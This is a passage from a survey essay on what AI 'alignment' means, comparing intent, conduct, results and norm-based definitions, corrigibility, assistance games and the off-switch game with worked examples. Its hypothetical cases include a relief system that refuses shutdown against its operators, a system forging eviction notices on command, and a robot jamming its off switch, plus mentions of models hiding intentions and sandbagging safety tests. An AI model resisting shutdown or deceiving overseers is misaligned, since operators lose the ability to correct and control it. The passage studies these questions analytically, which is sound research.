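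The landlord's system counts as aligned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write of aligning a robot with "the humans in its environment", which would include the tenants, but their game has only one human, and they leave groups with competing objectives to later work. If the landlord is that human, a system that frightens his tenants away is maximising the right reward. The relief system may also be aligned, because only the payoff matters here, not the order. If its operators care most about saving lives, ignoring their mistaken order gets them more of what they care about.

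Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare robots with employees. An employee has her own desires, so her employer has to give her incentives. But the researchers think a machine's misalignment comes entirely from missing information, since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. This is true of a robot that directly maximises the reward function its programmers wrote, but a trained system may end up with a different objective even if its programmers know the correct reward function.

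### Trying to do what someone wants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that depends on motives, known as intent alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines a system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares A to a human assistant who is doing her best for her employer. In his example about apples, the shopping assistant is trying to buy whatever its user wants, and is only wrong about what that is.

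Christiano means his definition *de dicto*, so the assistant's target is "what she wants", whatever that turns out to be. On a *de re* reading, the target would be the particular thing she wants, in this case oranges, and the assistant would not count as aligned because it isn't trying to buy oranges. Christiano thinks the *de re* reading is also defensible. But on his own reading, learning more about her tastes would make the assistant better at its job but no more aligned.

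Under Christiano's definition, a system can make much larger errors and still be aligned. It may overlook a harmful side effect, make a moral mistake, or build an unaligned system while trying to build an aligned one. It may also misjudge whether to ask about the fruit, which depends on how much the answer matters and how annoying the question would be. He thinks most of these errors are less urgent than bad motives and will need quite different techniques, so he wants a separate word for the problem of motives.

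On this definition the landlord's system is aligned, since he wants the notices forged. The relief system is not, because its operators want it to switch off and it is trying to do something else. This holds even if what they ultimately want is to save lives, because Christiano's definition refers to "what H wants it to do".

Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try. We cannot infer its motives from its training objective alone, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and few of them try to maximise that. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic. The three cases avoid the question of motives by stipulating them, which nobody can do for a real system. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a stereotypical bad case, in which a system wants the world to contain many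 paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. A chatbot that tries to get high ratings from its user is harder to classify, because the user does want good answers and usually rates them well.

Others have since used the term differently. In the forum discussion *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, one contributor uses it to mean following instructions as the person meant them. He attributes a much broader definition to the researcher Evan Hubinger, under which a system is intent aligned if, for any reason, it does something people want.

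### Conduct and results

Many papers define alignment by behaviour instead. Jha and colleagues quote the phrase "adhere to or act in accordance with human values" from one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also focus on behaviour when they propose aligning an assistant with the standards of its social role. Other researchers would call a system aligned if its effects on the world are good. Behaviour and results often diverge. For example, a reasonable guess about which fruit a user wants breaches no one's values, even if the user is disappointed.

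Forging eviction notices fails on both counts, whoever gave the order. The relief system succeeds if we judge by results, but whether it acted rightly depends on whether the values in question include respect for other people's authority to decide. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against his will has wronged him, even if the operation saves his life, and many people would think the same of a machine that overrules its operators. Others would say that the operators' authority matters little compared with the lives of people who never agreed to that authority.

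Judging alignment by results has the odd consequence that a system that would kill everyone if it escaped counts as aligned for as long as it is confined. Christiano avoids this by separating alignment from the control problem, a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Control covers every way of coping with a machine whose preferences differ from its operator's, including secure confinement, whereas alignment means avoiding that difference. Someone who prefers to judge by results can rightly reply that a catastrophe is no better for its victims if a well-meaning machine caused it by mistake. But an engineer who has seen only good results still needs to know the system's motives to predict what it will do in a new situation.

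### Rules that promote values

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment: a formal approach*, ask whether the norms that govern behaviour promote a given value. In their setting, many agents, human or artificial, share a regulated environment. They model the world as states and actions that lead from one state to another, and a norm changes which state an action leads to. For example, a worker receives her whole salary in a world without taxes, but only 80% of it under a norm that taxes income at 20%.

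A value is a preference between states. Prf(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 for how much an agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to some value, such as equality. A norm's degree of alignment with that value is the average preference per step, taken over every path through the world that the norm makes possible:

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

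Suppose the tax leaves two paths open. One has two steps, which score 0.5 and 0.1 for equality, and the other has a single step that scores −0.3. The three scores average 0.1, which is the tax's alignment with equality. If a rival norm's alignment is −0.1, the tax is better aligned by 0.2, a difference that Sierra and colleagues call relative alignment. Any realistic system has far too many paths to list, so they suggest sampling some at random. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same scheme for AI agents.

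This definition doesn't require agents to have any particular motives. Sierra and colleagues allow agents to have values that differ from those of their society, so by this definition a miser who pays his tax is as good as a philanthropist. The preferences must belong to someone, but that may be a piece of software, so one could calculate how well a norm serves the machine's values rather than ours. Averaging can also hide a disaster, since nine steps that score 0.1 and one that scores −0.9 average to zero. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that they give unlikely paths the same weight as likely ones, and suggest that the variation in the scores may matter as well as the mean.

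To apply the definition to the three cases, we have to ask which rule each system was following. "Buy what you think she likes, without asking" may serve the user's satisfaction well over a year, even if it sometimes produces the wrong fruit. "Do whatever the owner says" does badly for the tenants' security, though perhaps well for the owner's convenience. "Refuse to shut down whenever you judge that lives are at stake" also applies when a system judges wrongly, so it could do great harm on average even though refusing was right tonight. This seems a stronger objection to the relief system than any based on tonight alone.

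### Obedience, good judgement and corrigibility

The landlord's system follows its principal's wishes, while the relief system pursues good outcomes on its own judgement. Seth Herd, in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, reserves "value alignment" for a "sovereign" machine whose own values are close enough to ours, and uses "personal intent alignment" for a machine that does what its principal wants. He believes that confusing the two leads to disputes that are partly illusory. Optimists observe that language models already understand most instructions and roughly follow them. Critics answer that this does not give a machine good goals of its own. Both can be right, because the optimists are discussing intent alignment and the critics are discussing value alignment.

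Herd considers value alignment better "almost by definition", but also harder. He argues for starting with obedience mainly because it tolerates mistakes. If a system follows instructions even approximately, its principal can tell it to explain its goals, or to shut down while somebody repairs it. A machine with approximately good values might also come to understand them better over time, but nobody could order it to stop. The argument requires that the system obey at least those instructions, and that people notice its errors before they do serious damage. Herd thinks a gradual increase in capability would make this possible.

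Herd argues that a very capable machine could simply follow orders, because its goal could be a pointer to somebody else's goals. He is replying to the common suspicion that such a machine would have goals of its own and so would not obey. No human being is like this, but he sees nothing incoherent in the idea. In an earlier post, *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he argued that the machine should not even want to be helpful, because it would then have to decide for itself what helpfulness is. Its only motive would be to keep taking and following commands. Christiano's assistant has more discretion, since she works out what her employer wants.

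An obedient system can harm other people if the person controlling it wants it to. Herd, who prefers obedience as the target, admits that it "leaves fallible, selfish humans in charge". He expects developers to choose it anyway, partly because they prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving intent alignment first might increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, and proposes aligning machines with democratically chosen values instead. One reader of Herd's post objected that large groups have no common values. Others in the discussion answered that a political compromise acceptable to most people would be enough. Herd himself suggested using the overlap between people's values, such as the wish to do as one likes without interference, which would still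 protect people from whoever controls the system.

There are many positions between complete obedience and complete independence. *Types and degrees of alignment* lists ten, from a genie that does exactly what its owner tells it to a "Cincinnatus" that does what is necessary "whether the people like it or not". One is loyal to a single person but does what is best for him regardless of what he asks for, so a system can be loyal without being obedient.

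Corrigibility is also different from every kind of alignment. It is a lasting disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown, even when the system's objective is wrong. A machine whose only objective is to make paperclips, but which lets people switch it off, is corrigible and badly misaligned. A system can also be aligned without being corrigible. Suppose the relief system's operators press the shutdown button, but the system wrongly concludes that someone leaned on it by accident, and keeps running because it believes that is what they want. Christiano's definition allows for honest mistakes about what people want, like the shopping assistant's, so the system may still be aligned even though it has not shut down. Intent alignment therefore does not guarantee that a system will stop when told.

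Herd adds that people use "corrigibility" in two ways. Yudkowsky meant that an agent with goals of its own would let people correct it even though those goals give it reason to resist. Christiano and Max Harms use the word for something closer to Herd's personal intent alignment, in which the agent's main goal is to serve or obey the principal, so it has no such conflict. The table uses the general definition.

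| What the test examines | Buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Forges eviction notices when told to | Refuses shutdown and saves lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Not fully, because its estimate is wrong | Aligned with the landlord | Aligned, if its operators care most about lives |
| Intent | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Conduct | Aligned, if the guess was reasonable | Misaligned | Depends on how much the operators' authority counts |
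| Results | Misaligned, in a small way | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Norms | Depends on how often the rule goes wrong | Misaligned with the tenants' security | Depends on how often the rule goes wrong |
| Corrigibility | Corrigible, if it accepts being corrected | Corrigible, if the landlord can stop and change it | Not corrigible |

Judging by intent and judging by results give opposite verdicts in every column. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is aligned. Most readers will probably want to excuse the apples and condemn the forgery. Judging by conduct does both, but its verdict on shutdown depends on whoever decides what the values are.

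### How researchers use the term

Researchers who write about value alignment seldom choose explicitly among these definitions. McKinlay and colleagues searched the Scopus database in November 2023 for English-language computer science papers on the subject and got 734 results. They kept 128 after screening and added 44 from the bibliographies. They coded the abstract, introduction and conclusion of all 172, labelling passages by topic and grouping the labels into themes without starting from a fixed set of categories. They then coded in full the 85 papers that dealt with implementation.

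McKinlay and colleagues identify six themes: the reasons for studying value alignment and the approaches to it; its challenges; the nature of values; cognitive processes in people and machines; teamwork between people and machines; and the design of aligned systems. Where they found definitions of value alignment, these were "diverse and often shallow". Some authors wanted to coordinate objective functions, an idea McKinlay and colleagues trace to the work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Others, including Sierra and colleagues, defined alignment as a relation between norms and values. Still others stated a broad goal but gave little indication of how to reach it. Authors also used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that values are the most abstract, that people form goals by applying values to a situation, and that preferences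 rank the options.

One person did all the coding for the review, and the search ended before most of the research on today's language models. McKinlay and colleagues also meant to keep only papers that tried to define value alignment, so their sample probably makes the field look more careful than it is. They name three papers, however, in which the definition is missing.

They propose that value alignment is a continuing process between people and autonomous agents. Its aim is to express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings, while allowing for the cognitive limits of both sides and balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. This is a fair description of the work involved, but it describes an activity rather than a property of a system. We can't use it to judge any of the three cases, because the process could be going well in general even while a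 landlord's system forges the notices.

Jha and colleagues, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), go further and argue that the different meanings compete. An earlier essay by Grietzer (2024), *The problem with the word alignment*, had drawn on Jha's unpublished notes to complain that the word causes bias and confusion. The position paper distinguishes three ideals:

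- Task Reliability: a system is aligned if it does what its developers want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible.
- Social Judiciousness: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends.
- Takeover Avoidance: a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The main fear is that a system more capable than people would hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

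These don't exactly match the definitions in the table. Under Task Reliability, a system that doesn't know the user's taste in fruit is misaligned, which is the opposite of Christiano's view. The definition of Takeover Avoidance also fits its name poorly. The relief system optimises for something desirable, so the definition doesn't count it as misaligned. But it overrules its operators whenever it is certain, which is close to what people who worry about takeover fear.

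According to Jha and colleagues, work that serves one ideal can damage another. Their leading example is reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. This makes a model more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation. It also makes the model more competent, which someone who fears a takeover may not want without specific countermeasures, because a model that understands its situation better can also deceive its overseers better. Developers can also train a model to keep its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, free of anything objectionable. But the training may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intentions. In that case, Task Reliability improves while Takeover Avoidance gets worse. Task Reliability can also conflict with Social Judiciousness, since a recommender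 system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers intended may still leave its users addicted or polarised.

One of Jha and colleagues' examples works less well because the conflict falls within a single ideal, Task Reliability, which in their account includes reducing hallucination. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people, and they use this to show that better scores on mathematical benchmarks can come with worse behaviour elsewhere. Conflicts can also arise within Social Judiciousness. Jha and colleagues mention that IBM's face recognition software worked less well on darker-skinned people, and that IBM had tested such software within the New York police. More varied training data would reduce the errors, but it would not help people who object that the police might use the software against them, and it might make matters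 worse for them.

They reject the reply that a single ideal of alignment covers all these concerns, arguing that no ideal can unify aims when progress towards one sets back another. This doesn't follow. Health is a single ideal, although a drug may help the heart and harm the liver. A defender of one broad concept could say that alignment likewise has parts that developers must trade off against each other. But a developer who reports that a new method "improves alignment" would still have to say which part it improves and how it affects the rest.

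A more modest objection is that the ideals conflict only occasionally. Jha and colleagues grant that filtering the training data may serve both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance while reducing Task Reliability only a little, and that outside evaluations may be valuable from several points of view. They answer that nobody has published a positive argument that the ideals are generally in harmony. But they have shown only that the ideals can conflict, and have not measured how often this happens. They leave to future research how often reducing hallucination also improves the skills a model would need for deception, and whether models that understand their situation better are also better at deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

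They argue more convincingly that the ambiguity causes practical problems. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for appropriate technical methods of evaluation, but its discussion of auditing does not distinguish among the three ideals. An auditor might test a model for demographic bias when the regulator was worried about its ability to copy itself without permission, or the other way round, and these tests have little in common.

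## What it means for a system to be uncertain about its objective

Researchers who take value alignment to mean matching objectives proposed that a machine should be uncertain about its objective. They do not claim that all uncertainty makes a machine more careful. An agent that can never learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of all the reward functions it considers possible.

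### When uncertainty changes nothing

Suppose an office robot has time to make one batch of supplies: 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its owner needs only one of the two kinds, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Each item of the kind she needs is worth 1, and the rest are worth 0.

| Batch | Value if she needs paperclips | Value if she needs staples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
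| 90 paperclips | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 90 | 45 |

The robot makes 50 of each. Now take a second robot, which is certain that every paperclip and every staple is worth 0.5. It values 90 of either item at 45 and 50 of each at 50, so it makes the same batch. The two robots would agree about any other set of options too, because an action's expected value under several reward functions equals its value under their weighted average:

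p₁R₁(a) + p₂R₂(a) = R_average(a)

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, call this well known for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world. The first robot seems to be hedging, but the second makes the same mixed batch even though it is certain what things are worth. Likewise, if jamming the off switch is worthwhile for one robot, it is worthwhile for the other.

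The equivalence no longer holds once the robot can find out what its owner needs. Suppose asking her reduces the total value by 5. The robot will then make 90 of the right item, for a net value of 85 instead of 50. Asking would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the value by less than 40. The second robot would give up nothing for her answer, since it values 90 staples at 45 whatever she says. For asking to be worthwhile, the answer must also be able to change what the robot does. A robot that could make 90 of both items at once would have no reason to ask, however uncertain it was.

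In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sees the flow of information about preferences from people to a running machine as the main difference between his approach and earlier AI. If no such information can reach the machine, its designers might as well have given it a fixed objective.

### The assistance game

The assistance game is a model in which such information can arrive. In their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game between a person H and a robot R:

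M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in. In the office, a state records how many paperclips and staples the owner has and which round it is.
- A_H and A_R are the actions available to the person and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and both players' actions. If the staple machine breaks down one time in ten, T includes that.
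- Θ is the set of possible values of θ, the reward parameter that only the person observes and that stays the same throughout the game. R is the reward function the two players share.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives after *t* rounds counts for γ to the power *t* of its full value.

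In each round, both players act and see each other's actions, and the game moves to the next state. Both receive the reward, but the robot's strategy can depend only on the states and actions it has observed, so it cannot infer θ from the reward.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much less a reward is worth for each round of delay. Suppose the owner will be back in one round and can then say what she needs. If γ is 0.9, making 90 of the right item after she returns is worth 81 now, which beats 50 for an immediate mixed batch. If γ is 0.5, it is worth only 45, and the robot should start the mixed batch at once. The robot may lose less reward by watching her than by asking or waiting. Because the owner knows θ, her actions depend on it, so a robot that sees her shaking an empty stapler learns something about θ without interrupting her. The shared reward already gives the robot a reason to learn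 and the person a reason to teach, so nobody has to add a bonus for curiosity.

Games in which several players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. In this game, only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single decision-maker facing a partly hidden state can represent both players. They also proved that the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. However, the single decision-maker has to choose a complete rule for the person in every round, with one action for each possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removed this exponential growth in the number of rules by using the fact that the person already knows θ, and its method also allows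 for people who are not perfectly rational.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. They measure how much less the pair earns than the best joint strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. They present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that setting.

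### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A robot that watches someone at work needs a way to get from her actions to her preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning provides one. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, write it as Bayesian inference, where ζ is the observed sequence of states and actions and R is a candidate reward function:

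P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

P(R) is the prior. P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would have acted as she did. To calculate it, the observer needs a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is that they choose the best action always or most of the time.

This theory can mislead the observer. Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could reach the bakery through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it's unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. Suppose an observer starts with even odds and assumes that people go to their preferred place 90% of the time. The probability that Alice prefers fast food rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Now suppose the observer allows a 50% chance that she doesn't know about the building, and that anyone who doesn't know goes to the restaurant 90% of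 the time, whatever they prefer. Someone who prefers the bakery would then go to the restaurant with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the probability that Alice prefers fast food rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64.

Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in small mazes. Some walkers did not notice the shortcuts and reached the goal they preferred in only one maze out of three. A standard algorithm confidently inferred the wrong preference, while one that also estimated what the walker had noticed inferred the correct one. When 100 people judged the same routes, their answers were much closer to the second algorithm's than to the first's.

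Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person does her task as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use paperclips and staples to show how much a teacher can gain. A paperclip is worth θ to the teacher, who owns the robot, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She first makes two items of her choice while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, with no further contact. Because it will learn nothing more, the averaging result applies, and it acts on its mean estimate of θ.

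Suppose θ is 0.49, so the owner slightly prefers staples. If she acts like an expert who ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values both and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making only staples would give her 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), which exceeds 51 only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The owner can therefore do better by not acting as the robot assumes she will.

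The same effect appeared in a larger simulation. A program playing the person steered a robot round a grid, and the robot later had to find its own way from a random square. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator also visited the other rewarding area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the reward function better and lost less reward after instructive demonstrations. Instruction worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to be fairly efficient. A robot that expected random movement learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many reward functions that would lead to the same route.

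Since the demonstrators were programs, the experiment shows that teaching would help but not that people teach this way. Teaching also requires the person and the robot to interpret her actions the same way. If the owner makes staples to show the robot what she wants, but the robot thinks she is handling the staples herself, it will make 90 paperclips. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found that strategies that use the person's actions purely as messages can achieve optimal learning, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot misinterprets the messages.

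The person may not know θ either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models someone who is still learning which of several options she likes, like a gambler trying a row of unfamiliar slot machines. In simulations, a robot that understood how the person was learning improved results for most kinds of learner. But a robot that treated her early choices as settled preferences could leave her worse off than she would have been without help.

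### Learning first, or learning while helping

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a LessWrong post, describes a naive alignment plan that researchers discussed in the 2010s. They would apply inverse reinforcement learning to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it. Under this plan, the machine finishes learning about the reward function before it acts, then treats its average estimate as certain, however uncertain it was while learning.

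In an assistance game, the robot can learn what its owner wants while helping her. Suppose it doesn't know whether she wants paperclips or staples, and she is at lunch. Both need steel wire, so the robot can cut some now and ask her which to make when she gets back. A robot that had to finish learning before it started work would have to wait for her. It might also ask her about drawing pins, which it can't make. The robot in the assistance game doesn't ask about them, because her answer would not change what it does.

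Rohin Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* gives another reason not to optimise an inferred reward directly. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot that finds shoes in a neat row by the door can infer that somebody cares about them, even if nobody mentioned them. But if the robot simply maximises the reward it has inferred from the house, it will strongly favour leaving the house as it is. Shah calls this "status quo bias". He avoids it by having the robot treat the reward as something only the person knows, and use the state of the house to form a prior over it. The robot then leaves the shoes alone by default, but can learn from its owner that she wants them in the cupboard.

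*AssistanceZero* (2025) draws a similar contrast with current training methods. An assistant that only predicts a user's next action, as autocomplete does, may duplicate her work, whereas an assistant in an assistance game has a reason to do the part she is not doing.

### Russell's three principles

Russell set out the general proposal in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as three principles for the people who design machines:

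1. A machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

Russell's principles follow from his account of what went wrong in AI. The field took from philosophy and economics the view that to be intelligent is to act in ways that one can expect to achieve one's objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he accepts this for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but argues that machines should pursue ours. This treats value alignment as matching a machine's objectives to ours, and it yields the first principle. If designers could write down our objectives completely and correctly, they could build a machine that pursues them as a fixed goal. They seldom can, so Russell concludes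 that the machine will "necessarily be uncertain" about them. Since people cannot fully state what they prefer, the machine has to learn it from their behaviour, which includes what they say.

The second principle does not follow from ignorance alone, because a machine can be ignorant of our preferences without being uncertain about them, like the robot that was sure a paperclip and a staple were worth the same. To make a machine uncertain, designers have to give it a range of possible objectives and a way of learning which is right. Its uncertainty will cover only the objectives they included.

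Someone who reads value alignment in moral terms may object to the first principle. A machine that followed all three principles on behalf of the landlord who wants his tenants gone would learn how to please him. Russell lists the preferences of "evil individuals" and conflicts between people among the open problems. Kim and colleagues object that a machine cannot derive what it ought to do from facts about behaviour. This objection also applies to the first principle rather than the third, because Russell uses behaviour only as evidence of what people prefer. He openly states the separate moral premise that machines ought to serve those preferences.

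### Four kinds of uncertainty

A machine can be uncertain about many things besides a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a medical case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that, with a few changes, can illustrate the differences between these kinds of uncertainty. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for John's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

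Her uncertainty is about facts, and a laboratory could resolve it. An AI system in her position would have reason to choose the safe drug, order a test, and listen to anyone who knew more about the drugs. Factual uncertainty can prevent reckless mistakes, but it does not correct a wrong objective, and the laboratory would be just as useful to a system whose objective was to kill John.

A trained model's statistical confidence concerns its predictions, not its objective. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph of John's rash a 70% probability of showing eczema. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of such diagnoses are correct, and the clinic can send doubtful photographs to a dermatologist. This is useful as long as the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. But the 70% describes the rash, not what John wants or what the system is for. Similarly, a language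 model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next. The model may write that it is unsure what the user wants, but that does not show that it weighs several possible objectives when it acts.

Now suppose Jill has found the cure but has only one dose, and another patient wants it too. John asked first, but the other patient is in more pain. Jill faces moral uncertainty if she knows all the facts and what both patients want, but still doesn't know which consideration should prevail. She could follow whichever moral view she finds most probable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule would let someone who is 49% confident that a species of animal has moral standing inflict massive harm on it for a trivial human benefit.

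Many philosophers would rather weight how strongly each view favours an action by that view's probability. Suppose Jill assigns a probability of 0.6 to a view on which treating John is better by 10, and 0.4 to one on which it is worse by 20. The result is 6 − 8 = −2, so she should treat the other patient. But it is unclear what would make 10 on one view comparable with 20 on the other. If we halve the second view's numbers, the result is 6 − 4 = 2, and she should treat John. The same problem affects uncertainty about preferences. If the office robot's designers had scored each staple its owner needs at 10 instead of 1, and left paperclips at 1, the robot would have made 90 staples instead of a mixed batch, without learning anything more about its owner. The assistance game avoids the problem only because its designers put every possible reward on one scale.

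Moral uncertainty might restrain a system from doing something that a plausible moral view counts as an atrocity. But it gives the system less reason to accept correction than uncertainty about what its operator wants, because her order shows what she wants but may be weak evidence of what is right. It also does not fit easily into an assistance game, in which the person observes θ, because if θ stood for the true morality, the person would have to know what that was.

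Suppose, finally, that Jill knows what every drug does and has plenty of each, but drug A causes drowsiness and she doesn't know whether John would mind. She can ask him, or notice that he drives for a living. This is uncertainty about preferences, the kind that Russell's second principle requires. If a machine's objective is to give John what he wants, his responses to its plans are evidence about that objective, including any attempt to switch the machine off. On that basis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *The Off-Switch Game* that, under certain conditions, such a machine does best not to disable its off switch.

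## The off-switch game: the case that uncertainty produces deference

The coffee robot jammed its off switch because it treated the colleague as a hazard, with a 0.2 probability of pressing the switch and no reason to press it. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot works for the person at the switch, is unsure what she wants, and takes into account that she has reasons for pressing the switch. If she never makes mistakes, this robot has nothing to gain from disabling the switch and usually something to lose. Russell, one of the four researchers, regards the off switch as the core of the control problem, since people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too.

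### The game and its premises

The off-switch game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot moves first and is considering an action *a*, whose utility to the person is U_a. It can do *a* immediately, which includes disabling the switch or bypassing her in any other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose *a* to her and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

| Robot's choice | She presses the switch | She lets it go ahead |
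|---|---|---|
| Propose *a* and wait | 0 | U_a |
| Do *a* without asking | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The zero is only a reference point. The person is better off with the action than with the robot off if U_a is positive, and worse off if it is negative.

In Russell's example from *Human Compatible*, an AI assistant could book its user into an expensive hotel but doesn't know how much she would like it. Call the user Alice and the assistant Rob. The argument that Rob should ask her first has these premises:

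- Rob's only aim is to maximise Alice's utility, so the two share one payoff.
- Alice can't write down her utility function, but she knows what this particular booking is worth to her, and Rob knows nothing relevant that she doesn't.
- She allows the booking exactly when its utility is zero or more.
- Rob maximises expected utility and understands her answer correctly.
- Both of them know the rules of the game.
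- Asking costs nothing, so a hotel that Rob books after asking is worth as much as one it books at once.
- Once Rob has asked, Alice's answer is final.
- They play only one round.
- Rob has no other way of finding out what Alice wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss some of these premises, and later researchers identified others. For example, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the person in the original game knows everything the machine knows.

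### Why asking a rational person never loses

Take all the positive values that U_a might have, multiply each by its probability, and call the total G, for gains. Do the same for the negative values, drop the minus sign, and call the total L, for losses. Rob's three choices then have these expected utilities:

- Booking at once is worth G − L, because Alice gets the hotel whether she likes it or not.
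- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth G, because Alice refuses whenever the utility is negative, which turns every loss into a zero.

G cannot be smaller than G − L or smaller than 0, so asking never loses. If Rob gives some probability to the hotel being good for Alice and some to its being bad, both G and L are above zero, and asking is strictly better than either alternative. Rob's incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference between asking and the better of the other two choices:

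Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Asking spares Alice the possible losses if Rob would otherwise have booked, and secures the possible gains if Rob would otherwise have switched itself off.

In Russell's example, Rob considers every utility from −40 to 60 equally likely. The hotel is good for Alice with probability 0.6, and its average utility is then 30, so G is 0.6 × 30 = 18. It is bad for her with probability 0.4, and its average utility is then −20, so L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking at once is worth 18 − 8 = 10 and asking is worth 18, so the incentive to defer is 8.

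Suppose that Alice still refuses 40% of the time but does so at random, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Asking would then be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Rob expects from booking without asking, so he should not ask. A rational agent that expects to do good would not want to risk being switched off at random, for example by a bolt of lightning hitting the off switch. The difference between 6 and 18 comes entirely from the link between what Alice does and what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the comparison fails if Alice's answers can mislead.

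Nobody has to give shutdown its own carefully balanced score either, which Soares and colleagues found so difficult. Asking is better for Rob than either booking or switching itself off, so it has no reason to frighten Alice into pressing the button.

### How the incentive shrinks as certainty grows

Rob should ask even if it is almost sure that Alice will say yes, but it then gains very little. In a variation by Neth, Rob considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely, so it is 90% certain that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive to ask falls from 8 to 0.5.

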